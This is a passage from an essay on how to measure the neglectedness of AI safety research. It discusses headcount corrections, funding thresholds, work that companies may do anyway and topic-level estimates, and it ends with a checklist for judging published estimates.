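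Leech accepted that equal corrections would leave the ranking unchanged, but thought the absolute level still mattered. People who work on safety need to know how the future is likely to go, and he thought an important part of that was the question "is a giant wave of thousands of smart people going to come?" A safety organisation should hire ten more interpretability researchers if nobody is coming, but if thousands of academics are about to start work on interpretability, it might do more good by writing clear problem statements and building tools for them.

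Todd is right about choosing between causes, provided somebody has checked that the corrections are similar, but Leech is right about most decisions people make once they are in the field.

The absolute level also matters to a funder with a fixed standard. "Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions" recommends enthusiastic support for projects that cost less than about $5.4 million per basis point of risk reduction, which is what funders concerned about existential risk would pay on average if they spent all their money and removed the risk entirely. If a project appears to cost $3 million per basis point because the evaluator counted only direct effort, correcting by a factor of 2.7 raises the cost to $8.1 million, which no longer meets the standard. That is still far below $3 billion per basis point, the level at which the author would definitely reject a project.

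For someone choosing a career, how well she suits the work may matter more than any of these corrections. 80,000 Hours says the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. A person who would be excellent at AI safety research and mediocre at the alternatives shouldn't change her mind just because the field is 2.7 times as crowded as she thought. "Against neglectedness" goes further and argues for judging each combination of person and cause separately, because a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems.

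### Work that will happen anyway

The stock contains only past work, but a person-year added now will still be in it when dangerous systems arrive, so how much it adds to safety then depends on how large the stock is by that time. At its recent growth rate, the direct stock will be about 4.6 times as large in eight years. If all this work is interchangeable, a person-year added today will then be worth about a fifth of the value calculated from today's stock. Early work can be worth more if others build on it. 80,000 Hours has no general way to allow for future effort, though it suggests considering where a field's resources are heading.

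Much of the future work will come from companies. The commenter who was installing AI models in hospitals thought the commercial reasons to make models reliable were so strong that a lot of the work at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, was not neglected. Leech expected the economic incentive to solve safety problems to grow as AI became more capable.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) applies this to governments, foundations and others who support alignment research in the public interest. Alignment makes AI systems safer and more useful, and companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness, so public money for such work may only replace what a company would have spent. The paper recommends giving priority to projects that reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much more useful they make AI. A funder with plenty of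 money may still support projects with a lower ratio once it has paid for the best ones.

In a simple example, one project is worth 100 units, but there is an 80% chance that a company would soon do the same work. Another is worth 40 units, and the chance that a company would soon do it is 10%. If the researcher gets no credit for work that would have happened anyway, she adds 20 units on average with the first project and 36 with the second. She deserves some credit for finishing early if the company would have taken years. If her work leads the company's staff to move to another safety problem, little of her effort is wasted, but if they move to capabilities research, she may have done harm.

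We can't assume that companies will do all the safety research needed. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) states that AI safety "will not be solved on its own" and that an AI scientist won't solve it either. The essay leaves out the caveats, by its author's own account, but companies' incentives do have gaps. Leech noted that ordinary legal liability discourages harms short of a catastrophe. A company can't pay damages for a disaster that destroys it, so liability does much less to prevent the worst outcomes. Universities may not fill the gap. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and non-profits are doing a growing share of safety research, and they have more resources and can move faster than universities.

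A forecast that others will do the work can also turn out wrong because people believe it: if every donor leaves the problem to the others, nobody funds it. Leech thought normal academic incentives might one day produce far more safety work than deliberate efforts do, but only if nobody declared victory early and discouraged investment.

### What a single total hides

A total for the whole field is a poor guide for someone deciding which topic to work on. In the earlier made-up example, mainstream research raised the effort on reliability from 50 direct researchers to the equivalent of 350, but on deception only from 50 to 56. If both topics have the same constant *a*, the next researcher is worth 0.0029a on reliability and 0.0179a on deception, about six times as much.

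An evaluator who pools the topics would divide 2a by the total of 406 and get 0.0049a. That is 1.7 times too high for reliability and 3.6 times too low for deception. The uncorrected headcount of 100 gives 0.02a, which is seven times too high for reliability but only 12% too high for deception. Adding mainstream work to a single total can therefore make the estimate worse for a topic that mainstream research barely touches.

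Control looks like such a topic based on the conference papers, but a researcher should ask people in the area about unpublished work before concluding that nobody is working on it. She should also ask whether anyone has a promising idea for making progress.

Splitting a field into narrower topics can distort comparisons with other fields. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole. The best topic in AI safety should therefore be compared with the best topic in another cause, rather than with that cause's average.

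### Questions to ask about a published estimate

- What does the headcount include? Look for the definition, and check whether the figure is for one year or for the whole stock.
- Does the solvability figure cover the same work as the headcount? If it comes from experts, find out whether they were told to hold mainstream research fixed.
- If the estimate rests on past progress, whose progress was it? Results from outside the field should not count towards what its own members achieved.
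- Does it predict the value of future researchers? If so, it needs separate growth rates for direct and mainstream effort.
- Does it treat mainstream research as a substitute for direct work? If it simply adds the two together, it does, and it probably undervalues people who use mainstream tools to do something new.
- Did the evaluator correct the other causes in the comparison in the same way?
- How much of the work would somebody else do anyway, and how much later?
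- Does it give separate figures for different topics? If not, it can't tell a researcher which one to choose.
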